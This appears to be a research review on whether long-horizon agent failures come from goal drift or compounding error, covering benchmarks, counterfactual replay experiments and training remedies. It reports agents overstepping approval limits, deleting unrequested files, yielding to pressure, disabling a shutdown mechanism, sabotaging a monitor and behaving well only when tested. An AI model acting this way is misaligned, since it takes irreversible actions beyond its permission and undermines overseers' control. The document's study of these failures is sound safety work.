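The same label also covers a real incident in which an OpenClaw agent refused a request several times and then gave in to emotional pressure. Each refusal was correct, so there were no earlier mistakes to accumulate. Many failures that do involve accumulation may carry another label. In their worked examples, the researchers checked first for environment errors, then for instruction errors and false assumptions, and only then for the remaining categories. If the judge worked in a similar way, a run that began with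 a misread instruction and got steadily worse would count as an instruction error. This may help explain why the figure is only 0.1%, far below Sinha and colleagues' rough estimates for three other benchmarks.

A second set of labels has the same weakness with respect to drift. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios in which an agent has a task, some tools and a limit on what it may do without approval. They analyzed 170 unsafe runs in detail. The main cause in 48 runs was poor reasoning about authority, such as treating a pending approval as an approval. In 40 the agent gave in to pressure, in 29 it misread the context, and in 26 it failed to think through the consequences. In 19 of the 29 misreadings, the agent took a request for options or analysis as an order to act. Failure to act on a correction was the main cause in only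 5 runs.

Objective drift was the main cause in 13 runs, all from scenarios that the researchers had designed to produce it. In one, DeepSeek-V3.2 has to recommend inexpensive headsets for a support team. In the first message, the simulated user says that reliability and a professional appearance matter and asks for the stronger brand as the main recommendation. The agent complies. Under the scenario's rules, the judge is right to call this a change of objective without confirmation, but the agent was following a newer request from the user, in its first turn, before a long record had built up. In 8 of the 13 runs, the first unsafe act came within two turns.

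Labels of this sort are more useful for questions that can be answered from the trajectory. A reader can check whether a constraint was still in the context when the agent broke it, and so tell whether the agent neglected the constraint or lost it through compaction. A reader can also check whether an error message appeared and what the agent did next. But "deviated from the goal" and "planning error" describe what happened, and each is compatible with several causes. The definition of drift depends on what a fresh copy of the agent would have done in the same situation, which a log doesn't show.

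### Whether danger rises with the number of turns

The same scenarios provide one of the few direct comparisons of shorter and longer runs. In the main experiment, a model plays a user who has up to four turns to press the agent to overstep. The simulated user adapts to what the agent does, for instance by urging it to carry on when it pauses to check something. Jia and colleagues reran 180 of the scenarios with a limit of ten turns, keeping the agent's model and instructions the same. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

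| Scenarios | Pairs of runs | Unsafe within 4 turns | Unsafe within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Other kinds | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |

The overall increase is statistically significant (p = 0.035). The test counts only scenarios whose outcome differed between the two limits, and this p-value implies that 17 were unsafe only with the longer limit and 6 only with the shorter one. Those 6 illustrate how noisy a single run of each scenario is. For long-horizon instability, the p-value of 0.031 implies that 6 scenarios changed, all from safe to unsafe with the longer limit.

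The risk of failure per turn appears to fall as runs get longer, even though the share of unsafe runs grows. If 43.3% of runs go wrong within four turns at a constant risk, the risk is about 13% per turn, and about 76% should go wrong within ten turns. Only 49.4% did. Even in the scenarios for long-horizon instability, 80% went wrong, compared with the 92% expected at a constant risk.

As with the falling hazard in METR's data, differences in difficulty between scenarios could explain the apparent fall. Some runs also ended before the limit because the agent gave a final answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the hazard within a given scenario rises, falls or stays the same. It does show that extra turns give an agent more opportunities to fail when the user keeps pushing.

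The middle rows of the table are weak evidence for compounding error. Long-horizon instability, which the researchers define as the compounding of local errors and incomplete memory, increased, whereas objective drift did not. However, this difference rests on six scenarios, and the category names are again misleading. In the detailed analysis, 14 unsafe runs came from scenarios for long-horizon instability. Pressure from the user was the main cause in 8 of them, typically because the agent skipped a final consistency check when the user wanted the work finished. Objective drift often happened in the first turn or two, so longer runs could add few new cases.

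### Agents that refuse more after routine work

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, June 2026) found that agents became safer as a session went on. The agents received up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files, and then a harmful request that required the same tools. The 400 harmful requests included fraud, privacy violations and unauthorized access. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent did something harmful or intended to.

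| Model | Safe with no earlier tasks | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

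All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points. For the two Llama models, more than half of the gain came from the first task, so they seem to perform unusually badly at the start of a session.

Agents were safer after ordinary tasks, even though the context then contained up to 20 examples of the agent doing as it was told, a pattern a model might be expected to continue. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of these examples by replacing the agent's earlier replies with agreeable phrases like "Sure, I can help." After 20 tasks with such replies, Llama-3.3-70B was safe 86% of the time, compared with 62% after real work. When they kept the real replies but replaced the users' requests with random text, the model barely improved, from 24% to 26%. They suggest that a series of ordinary requests puts the model into the role of a careful agent. This explanation is a guess, and it fits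 some models better than others, since Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53% to 73% with random requests. The artificial replies also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, so part of the 86% may reflect a reduced ability to do any task, harmful or not.

These results don't contradict the comparison of four and ten turns, because here the user asks for the harmful act, and a safe agent only has to refuse. Yue asked for nothing harmful, and neither did the owners of the databases and files that other agents deleted. An agent that gets better at recognizing fraud may not get better at noticing that a folder contains links to live data.

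The 20 tasks were also separate requests, so a mistake in the third had no effect on the tenth. A long project where every step depends on earlier work has many more ways to go wrong. The study also used open models, most of them small. Still, it is evidence against a general claim that a long context makes a model less careful. The effect seems to depend on what fills the context, with routine work making refusals more likely and repeated pressure making violations more likely.

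### Overstepping without a long run

Agents also exceed their instructions in short tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small, clearly bounded tasks in real software projects, such as completing one function, deleting one file, moving a function to another file or running a test. They compared each project before and after the task to see whether the agent had deleted files without being asked. They also used a language model to check the logs for unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages.

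| Harness and model | Unrequested file deletions in file tasks | Unnecessary environment changes when running or testing code |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 53.0% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 28.0% |

All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The differences between harnesses are likely to last longer. GPT-5 changed the environment unnecessarily in 0.5% of cases with one harness and 16.5% with another. Do and colleagues traced some of OpenHands' violations to its file tool, which combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even when the task only requires reading.

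Some of the deletions should not count as overreach. In one kind of file task, the researchers had moved a file from another project into a folder, and the agent had to find and remove it. Agents often removed the wrong file without checking which files the project used. They were pursuing the assigned goal with a false belief about which file didn't belong, as in the earlier invented case of the two folders.

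The judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions about the environment, but on only 72% of decisions about whether the agent had done what the task required. The researchers attributed the lower figure to the need to follow every action through a long log. A program can detect the file deletions without a judge by comparing the two lists of files.

Even without drift or compounding error, an agent that deletes a file it wasn't asked to delete in 12% of file tasks has about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in twenty independent tasks.

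## Tests that can tell the two explanations apart

Telling goal drift from compounding error takes an experiment, because a finished log doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different history. A skeptic could object that no experiment will help, because the two explanations describe the same thing.

1. A model's weights stay fixed during a run.
2. Apart from chance, the model's next action therefore depends only on its context.
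3. Late in a long run, most of the context consists of the agent's own actions and their results.
4. So if the agent acts well at step 4 and badly at step 400, the cause is a history that it helped to write.

On the skeptic's view, "the goal drifted" and "the errors compounded" both describe a model responding to its own record. Some of the evidence seems to support this view, since in both the running-sum test and the fund simulation, the researchers suggested that the model was continuing a pattern in its record.

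The first two steps are true unless somebody trains the model while it works. The third usually is, although web pages and other people's messages can also fill a context. But the skeptic's conclusion doesn't follow from these steps. Suppose two drivers heading to the city leave the highway, one because of a misprinted sign and the other because the sunshine makes the beach seem like a better destination. Both responded to what they saw on the road, but if someone corrects the sign, only the first will continue to the city.

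Researchers can change an agent's history in the same way. Correcting the small mistakes in it should prevent the failure if they led to it, but should make little difference if the goal has drifted, and the agent will continue competently toward the wrong result. A single mechanism can still produce both failures, even if it responds differently to the two changes.

The skeptic has a better case when the mistakes are themselves steps toward a rival goal. Suppose an agent forgets to ask for approval before deleting an email, and the record of that omission makes it skip later requests too. Correcting the omissions would also remove the supposed drift. In this case, it helps to give the agent a new way to reach the rival goal. An agent that is only repeating itself will keep deleting emails one by one, while an agent that now aims for an empty inbox should also use a "clear all" command it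 has never used before.

### Why one run is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), showed that many different goals can make the same behavior optimal. They represent a goal as a reward for each situation the agent can be in. Let the vector $R$ list these rewards. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when the agent behaves as observed, and $P_a$ the same table when it takes action $a$. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observed behavior is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

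$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. Each row therefore says that the agent could not gain by taking action $a$ once and then returning to its usual behavior. A whole region of rewards satisfies these inequalities. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent that wants nothing loses nothing by any action.

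Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change how the agent should act. They show that an experimenter can remove the rest by watching the agent in several well-chosen environments, each of which adds inequalities and shrinks the region. For example, an agent that has deleted 200 old advertisements may be sorting mail as instructed, or it may be emptying the inbox. If the next old message is a signed contract, only an agent that is emptying the inbox should delete it.

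That proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, which we can't assume if we suspect it of making errors. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a reward $R$ combined with a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. If a planner and a reward explain the behavior, their opposites together explain it too. For example, an agent that deletes a user's files may be trying to destroy them and doing it well, or trying to protect them and doing it very badly.

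Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity, and neither does preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does at every moment. They also argue that an agent with the opposite goals that always acts against them is about as simple an explanation as the sensible one. An observer has to add an assumption about how rational the agent is.

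The choice between goal drift and compounding error has the same structure. Drift changes the agent's reward but not its planner, while compounding error makes its plans worse under the same reward. Observers who treat skill as a sign of drift assume that the agent is about as able late in a run as it is on short tasks. That assumption also needs testing.

Researchers who investigate alarming behavior also have to tell competing explanations apart. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent could be scheming against its developers or it could be confused, and each would need a different fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real case, in which some models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda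 traced this behavior to confusion, although it had looked like self-preservation.

### Running the same task many times

The simplest test is to run the same task repeatedly without changing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error into bias, which comes from its average behavior, and variance, which comes from differences between runs.

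One of their benchmarks is SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and a set of tests checks the result. For a task with $T$ tests, let $q_j$ be the share of runs that pass test $j$. Their formula then simplifies to

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_j (1-q_j)}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_j (1-q_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_j q_j(1-q_j)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

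Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose three agents each attempt a task ten times, and the task has two tests.

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

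Agents A and B fail equally often, but A always fails in the same way. Agent C makes the fewest errors but has the highest error-incoherence, because its failures are exceptions to what it normally does.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini at least 30 times on each of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. They also tested these models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and on safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

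They also compared runs of the same task, because longer tasks may simply be harder. They split each task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer half had nearly the same average score but clearly higher error-incoherence, so its failures were less predictable but no more frequent.

It is less certain that length causes the inconsistency. A run may become long because something unusual went wrong early. Some problems can also be approached in several ways, which could produce both longer runs and more varied results. The researchers also stopped any SWE-bench run that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored it as though the agent had changed nothing. If only some of the long runs reached that limit, the rule would add variance.

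In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks then had to continue for 2,048 steps from their own outputs. This is behavior cloning with only one possible goal. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which the researchers took as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

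### The dispute over the results

The sharpest criticism came from the LessWrong user RobertM, who objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper defined "incoherence" as a ratio and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent, as agent C does, and the score doesn't show that it would be bad at pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong aim, and that the paper emphasized the few experiments in which larger models were less consistent.

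One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher added that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in its current version.

Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologized for a hasty blog post about the work and revised it, but defended the paper. He wrote that the effect of model size was mixed but the effect of task length was "extremely robust". He also answered the charge that the paper ignored models that hide their aims, arguing that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is right if the model acts on its aim during the test, but RobertM was concerned about models that behave well while being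 tested, and repeating the test would not expose those.

Another commenter wondered whether the result was trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. It isn't trivial for SWE-bench, because if every test has the same pass rate $q$, error-incoherence is also $q$, so making all the tests equally harder would lower error-incoherence. The finding about length holds despite these criticisms, but it concerns differences between runs.

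### Variance is not compounding error, and bias is not drift

Measuring variance and bias does not reliably separate compounding error from goal drift, because drift can produce variance too. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up during a run unless something corrects it, which fits compounding error, but they did not test how the buildup happens.

Suppose an agent's goal drifts in 30 of 100 runs, at unpredictable steps, and each drifted run ends with a deleted database. The error is 0.3, of which 0.21 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.7. Yet within each of those 30 runs, the agent pursued the wrong goal consistently.

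Compounding error can look like bias. If two folders have nearly identical names, every run may confuse them at the same step and then make the same series of mistakes. An agent that had the wrong goal from the start will also fail the same way each time, without any drift. A lost instruction can produce the same failure in every run or different failures, depending on whether the summaries always omit it.

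Similar errors within one transcript don't distinguish the two explanations either. Drift and self-conditioning both produce them, the first because the actions serve one goal and the second because the model copies its earlier output. Repeated runs without intervention give a baseline failure rate, which any change to the history has to lower.

### Changing the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a standard for such tests. The experimenter restores the agent's files and programs to their mid-run state, changes only the part of the history thought to cause the failure, and lets the same agent continue.

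Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet replace these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how editing a model's prompt would change its behavior. Agents with such tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether correcting an earlier mistake could rescue a failed run. It restored each run to an earlier step, replaced one action, and let the same agent continue five times. To allow for luck, it also replayed the original action five times and subtracted its success rate from the new action's. If three of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old, the score is 40 percentage points.

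The agents were small models doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers or handling a product recall. The 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps. When Grok 4.7 chose which step to go back to and the replacement action, the score averaged 51.3 points. One corrected action was often enough for the agent to finish the original task on its own, which is what compounding error predicts. But the tasks offered no tempting rival goal, and going back to an earlier step also erases any drift that began after it.

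Editing the record alone tends to have smaller effects. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, it rose by 0.069. The gain was nearly the same, 0.068, when the filler was as long as the original replies, so a shorter context does not explain it.

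They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of them. That share is probably somewhat too high, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the models' answers can vary between attempts.

An experimenter also has to decide whether to repair the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix one bug after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they worked on code changed by their own earlier fixes. If the experimenter corrects the record but leaves the code broken, the agent sees a history that could not have produced the files. Testing compounding error as a whole requires correcting both, while separating self-conditioning from damage to the files requires correcting one at a time.

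**Restating the goal.** Repeating the original instruction in a new message should help an agent that has drifted, but not one that is already trying to follow the instruction. The reminder also signals to the agent that somebody is watching and thinks it needs reminding, so runs without the reminder should get a neutral message of the same length.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* describes "commitment drift" as well as binding drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so this report counts it as a lost instruction. A general reminder should fix commitment drift, but binding drift may need a message that names what the goal applies to, such as the stocks the agent ought to sell.

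**Restoring a lost rule.** *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps a run fixed up to one decision, edits only what the model can see at that point, and compares the resulting choices. It distinguishes information that is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. If a rule is missing from a summary, the experimenter should restore it there rather than in a new message, which would also act as a reminder. If the rule was visible all along but the agent obeys it only when it appears closer to the decision, the rule was buried.

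**Handing the run to a fresh agent.** A fresh copy of the agent gets the current files and the original instructions but no history, which is the condition in the definition of drift. If the fresh copy does well, the history caused the failure. The test doesn't show whether the harm came from a rival goal or from a record full of mistakes.

The fresh copy should not simply receive the old record as another agent's work, because that label alone could improve the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as the model's own reasoning.

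**The experimenter can present the late choice at step 1**, with undamaged files and no history. An agent that has had the wrong goal all along should make the same bad choice, as the second of the three invented coding agents did when it deleted the tests at step 3.

All of these experiments depend on restoring a saved state accurately, and errors in restoration can be easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so the fault would not have changed a conclusion in this case.

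### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the experimenter corrects only mistakes made in pursuit of the original goal, and leaves the rest of the history alone.

| Change | Goal drift | Compounding error | Lost instruction | Wrong goal from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier mistakes in files and record | Little change | Large improvement | Little change | Little change |
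| Restate the goal | Usually improves | Little change | Improves if the message includes the lost rule | Little change |
| Put the lost rule back in the summary | Nothing to restore | Nothing to restore | Large improvement | Nothing to restore |
| Give a fresh agent the files and instructions, without the history | Pursues the right goal | Improves if the record did the harm, but not if damaged files did | Follows the rule | Fails as before |
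| Present the same choice at step 1 | Chooses well | Chooses well | Chooses well | Chooses badly |

Only the first two rows separate drift from compounding error, and the second is less reliable because an agent that ignores a reminder may still have drifted. In the fund experiments, some models kept buying for the old goal even after researchers had rewritten the system prompt. The last column also has exceptions. A clearer restatement would help an agent that had misread an ambiguous instruction from the start, and a model that seeks its grader's approval might treat the reminder as a clue about what the grader wants.

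### An example with two causes

Suppose an agent is moving a dental clinic's patient records into a new system. Its instructions are to transfer every patient's record, delete the test entries, and ask before deleting anything else. At step 120 it wrongly lists 400 real patients as test entries in its notes. Separately, the new system rejects many records because of formatting faults, and the agent spends 200 steps clearing the list of rejections. At step 340 it starts deleting patients' records.

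The log fits both explanations. The agent may still be following its instructions but be misled by its notes, which would be compounding error. Or its goal may have drifted over 200 steps of clearing rejections, so that it now aims to empty the list, and deletion is the quickest way to do that.

The engineers restore the run to step 339 and confirm that the instructions are still in the context. They also give fresh copies of the agent a few rejected records at step 1, and the copies ask before deleting any. These results make it unlikely that the agent lost the instructions or had the wrong goal from the start. The engineers then continue the run 100 times in each of four conditions. They either correct the notes, in both the files and the record, or leave them unchanged, and they either restate the instructions or send a neutral message. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the transfer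 without deleting a patient.

The first three rows below show what different causes would produce, and the last row shows the invented result. Every row starts at 20% and ends at 90%, so only the middle columns help tell the causes apart.

| Cause | Nothing changed | Notes corrected | Instructions restated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error alone | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Goal drift alone | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
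| An early mistake that does harm only by setting off drift | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The clinic's agent | 20% | 60% | 30% | 90% |

Each change helps the clinic's agent, and neither is enough alone. Correcting the notes adds 40 points without the reminder and 60 points with it, which might suggest that the two causes make each other worse. But in both cases it triples the success rate, and restating the instructions multiplies the rate by one and a half whether or not the notes are correct. Two independent causes produce this pattern when either can ruin a run. If a run escapes the effect of the false notes with probability 1/3, escapes drift with probability 2/3, and escapes all other problems with probability 0.9, then its chance of success is

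$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.2.$$

The order of testing matters too. Restating the instructions while the notes are still false raises success from 20% to 30%, but with 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. Engineers who ran only this test could easily conclude that there was no drift. Once the notes are correct, the same reminder raises success from 60% to 90%, well outside the margin, because false notes no longer ruin most of the runs that the reminder would save.

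In 2/9 of the unchanged runs (about 22%), each cause would be enough on its own to ruin the outcome. A judge who had to label such a run as either drift or compounding error would name one cause and leave out the other.

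## What each explanation implies for prevention

The failure in the clinic example had two causes, and when the engineers removed one, the other remained. Developers face the same problem because most remedies address a single cause. Most tests of these remedies have used small models, on tasks where the agent could not destroy anything of value.

### If errors compound: training on the agent's own mistakes

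DAgger has an expert say what to do in situations the learner's own actions led to. For language agents, the expert is usually a stronger model (the teacher) and the learner a smaller one (the student). *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why the original algorithm doesn't transfer directly. It may only become clear many steps later whether an agent's action was right, so a teacher can't always judge it immediately. DAgger also treats the expert's answers as correct, but teacher models make mistakes.

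*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger for coding agents. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the harness carries out the teacher's action or the student's. The teacher acts often at first and less often as training goes on. Whichever of them acts, the researchers record what the teacher would have done and train the student to copy it. The teacher's early turns matter because a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher is then demonstrating actions in runs that are already hopeless. In a simpler variant, the student begins each run and the teacher finishes it.

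On-policy distillation is a close relative in which the student acts alone. The teacher reads the student's text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\big\|\,T(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $T$ the teacher and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how much their predictions differ. The idea from DAgger is in the subscript: the histories $h$ come from the student's own runs. In behavior cloning they would come from the teacher's.

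Li and colleagues compared these methods on 466 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
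| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixed method beat on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks for each student. Either gap could be due to chance, though the methods rank in the same order at both student sizes. Reinforcement learning used a much smaller set of training tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence against it.

The researchers also measured how far the 4B student's predictions were from the teacher's during the student's own runs. Training the student to copy the teacher's runs reduced the difference from 0.27 to 0.10 at first, but further training raised it to about 0.126. With the mixed method, the difference stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, since extra training on the teacher's runs doesn't prepare the student for its own.

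Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that compounding error does not fully explain what goes wrong in on-policy distillation. They found the points from the fifth turn on where an untrained student disagreed most with its teacher, and had the teacher take over from each one eight times. If the student had strayed beyond what the teacher could handle, the teacher should have failed too. In the simulated household ALFWorld, the teacher finished 44.2% of the time and the student 39.9%. In the online shop WebShop, the figures were 10.2% and 6.1%.

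Compounding error may explain more of these failures than Zhao and Yu suggest. The teacher failed most of the time when it started from these states. When it started from scratch on other tasks in the same environments, it succeeded 63.1% of the time in the household and 33.5% in the shop. The student's mistakes had probably made the tasks harder to finish, although the teacher also had fewer turns left.

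Their more original finding is that the teacher's token-by-token scores did little to discourage delay. Another look around always seems reasonable when judged one token at a time, so the student kept looking until it ran out of turns. Zhao and Yu therefore had the teacher score the student's text when given one of its own successful endings. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without the ending, and used the copy to train students. Across twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment, this method beat the best of three rival methods by 12.8 percentage points on average.

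### Training agents to recover

Distillation requires a better agent to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, but a score at the end of a run doesn't show which step went wrong. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) adds practice at recovering from errors. Li and Cai first used a judge model to examine runs by Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of tool use in conversation. The judge found errors in 84% of the runs, and the agent had later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps.

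1. Find two runs of the same task that begin identically and then end with different scores, or a single run that goes around in a loop.
2. Have a stronger model write a hint about what the agent should reconsider.
3. Restore the environment to a point after the questionable steps, insert the hint and let the agent continue.
4. Train the agent on the continuation with the hint removed, and reward it according to how much better it ended than the original run.

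The 8B model's overall score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for a standard reinforcement learning method. The 4B model's score rose from 33.2 to 36.6, compared with 35.1 for the standard method. Li and Cai also introduced a more precise way to credit individual actions, which by itself brought the 8B model to 43.2, so the recovery runs added about two points.

The effect on recovery was small. Standard reinforcement learning left the share of corrected steps almost unchanged, and ReflectPO raised it by a further 2.5 percentage points. The trained agent made fewer errors but still failed to correct roughly four in five of them.

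### Checkpoints and rollback

A harness can also limit how far an error spreads by saving the state of the run and returning to it. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps, and at each checkpoint the agent has a probability $d$ of noticing an earlier mistake and going back to the last checkpoint before it. Each mistake then wastes $k/d$ steps on average. A task of $H$ steps with an error rate of $e$ wastes roughly

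$$\frac{eHk}{d}$$

steps, which grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. In the earlier example with $e = 0.001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, an agent that never recovered lost 368 steps. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, it wastes 50 if it always notices and 250 if $d$ is 0.2. Rollback therefore depends on detection, which is where the computer-use agents of Hu and colleagues did badly.

An agent that returns to an earlier state and remembers nothing may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but keeps information from the earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also keeps selected information, including the objective, facts about the environment and an analysis of the failure, but drops the agent's notes on the current state, which would be false after the rollback. It raised average success rates by at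 most 6.57 percentage points over comparable methods.

Rollback can't undo what has already happened outside the saved environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint could lead to a double payment. After a rollback, an agent may word its request slightly differently, so the server treats it as a new one. Intervening can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded, so the timing of a rollback affects the result.

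### If the goal drifts: reminders

The simplest remedy for drift is to repeat the goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* with three small models playing shop or airline customers, each given a goal and a personality. They restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift by how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation.

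The reminders reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. They raised a judge model's ratings of consistency with the goal and the assigned personality by 16% to 27%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rating rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5. The paper contains a second set of figures for the same comparison that doesn't match the first, so the exact sizes are doubtful. The difference usually fell right after a reminder, but in some cases rose again within a few turns.

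Even without reminders, the difference did not grow as the conversations went on, so the reminders improved a steady level of performance and did not reverse a decline. Dongre and colleagues explain the steady level by a force that pulls the model back toward its goal. They fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise},$$

where $D_t$ is the difference at turn $t$, and interpreted a negative $b$ as that force. But if $D_t$ simply varied at random around a fixed level, $b$ would be about −1, and their estimates without reminders were between −0.96 and −1.43. The data do suggest that a bad turn didn't make the next one worse, which is some evidence against compounding error in these conversations. They don't show that anything pulls the model back.

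The timing of reminders also matters. Gamage, whose agents increasingly ignored a ban on bullet points, recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. By roughly those turns, the models obeyed the ban only half the time, so waiting that long would be too late. With 20 additional tool descriptions in the context, Qwen 3.5 obeyed the ban in only 10% of runs at turn 5.

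The coding agent's harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) instead inserts each reminder when the agent reaches the relevant decision. Bui offers this as a lesson from building the system. The earlier finding that models obey a rule more often when it appears close to the decision gives some reason to expect this to work.

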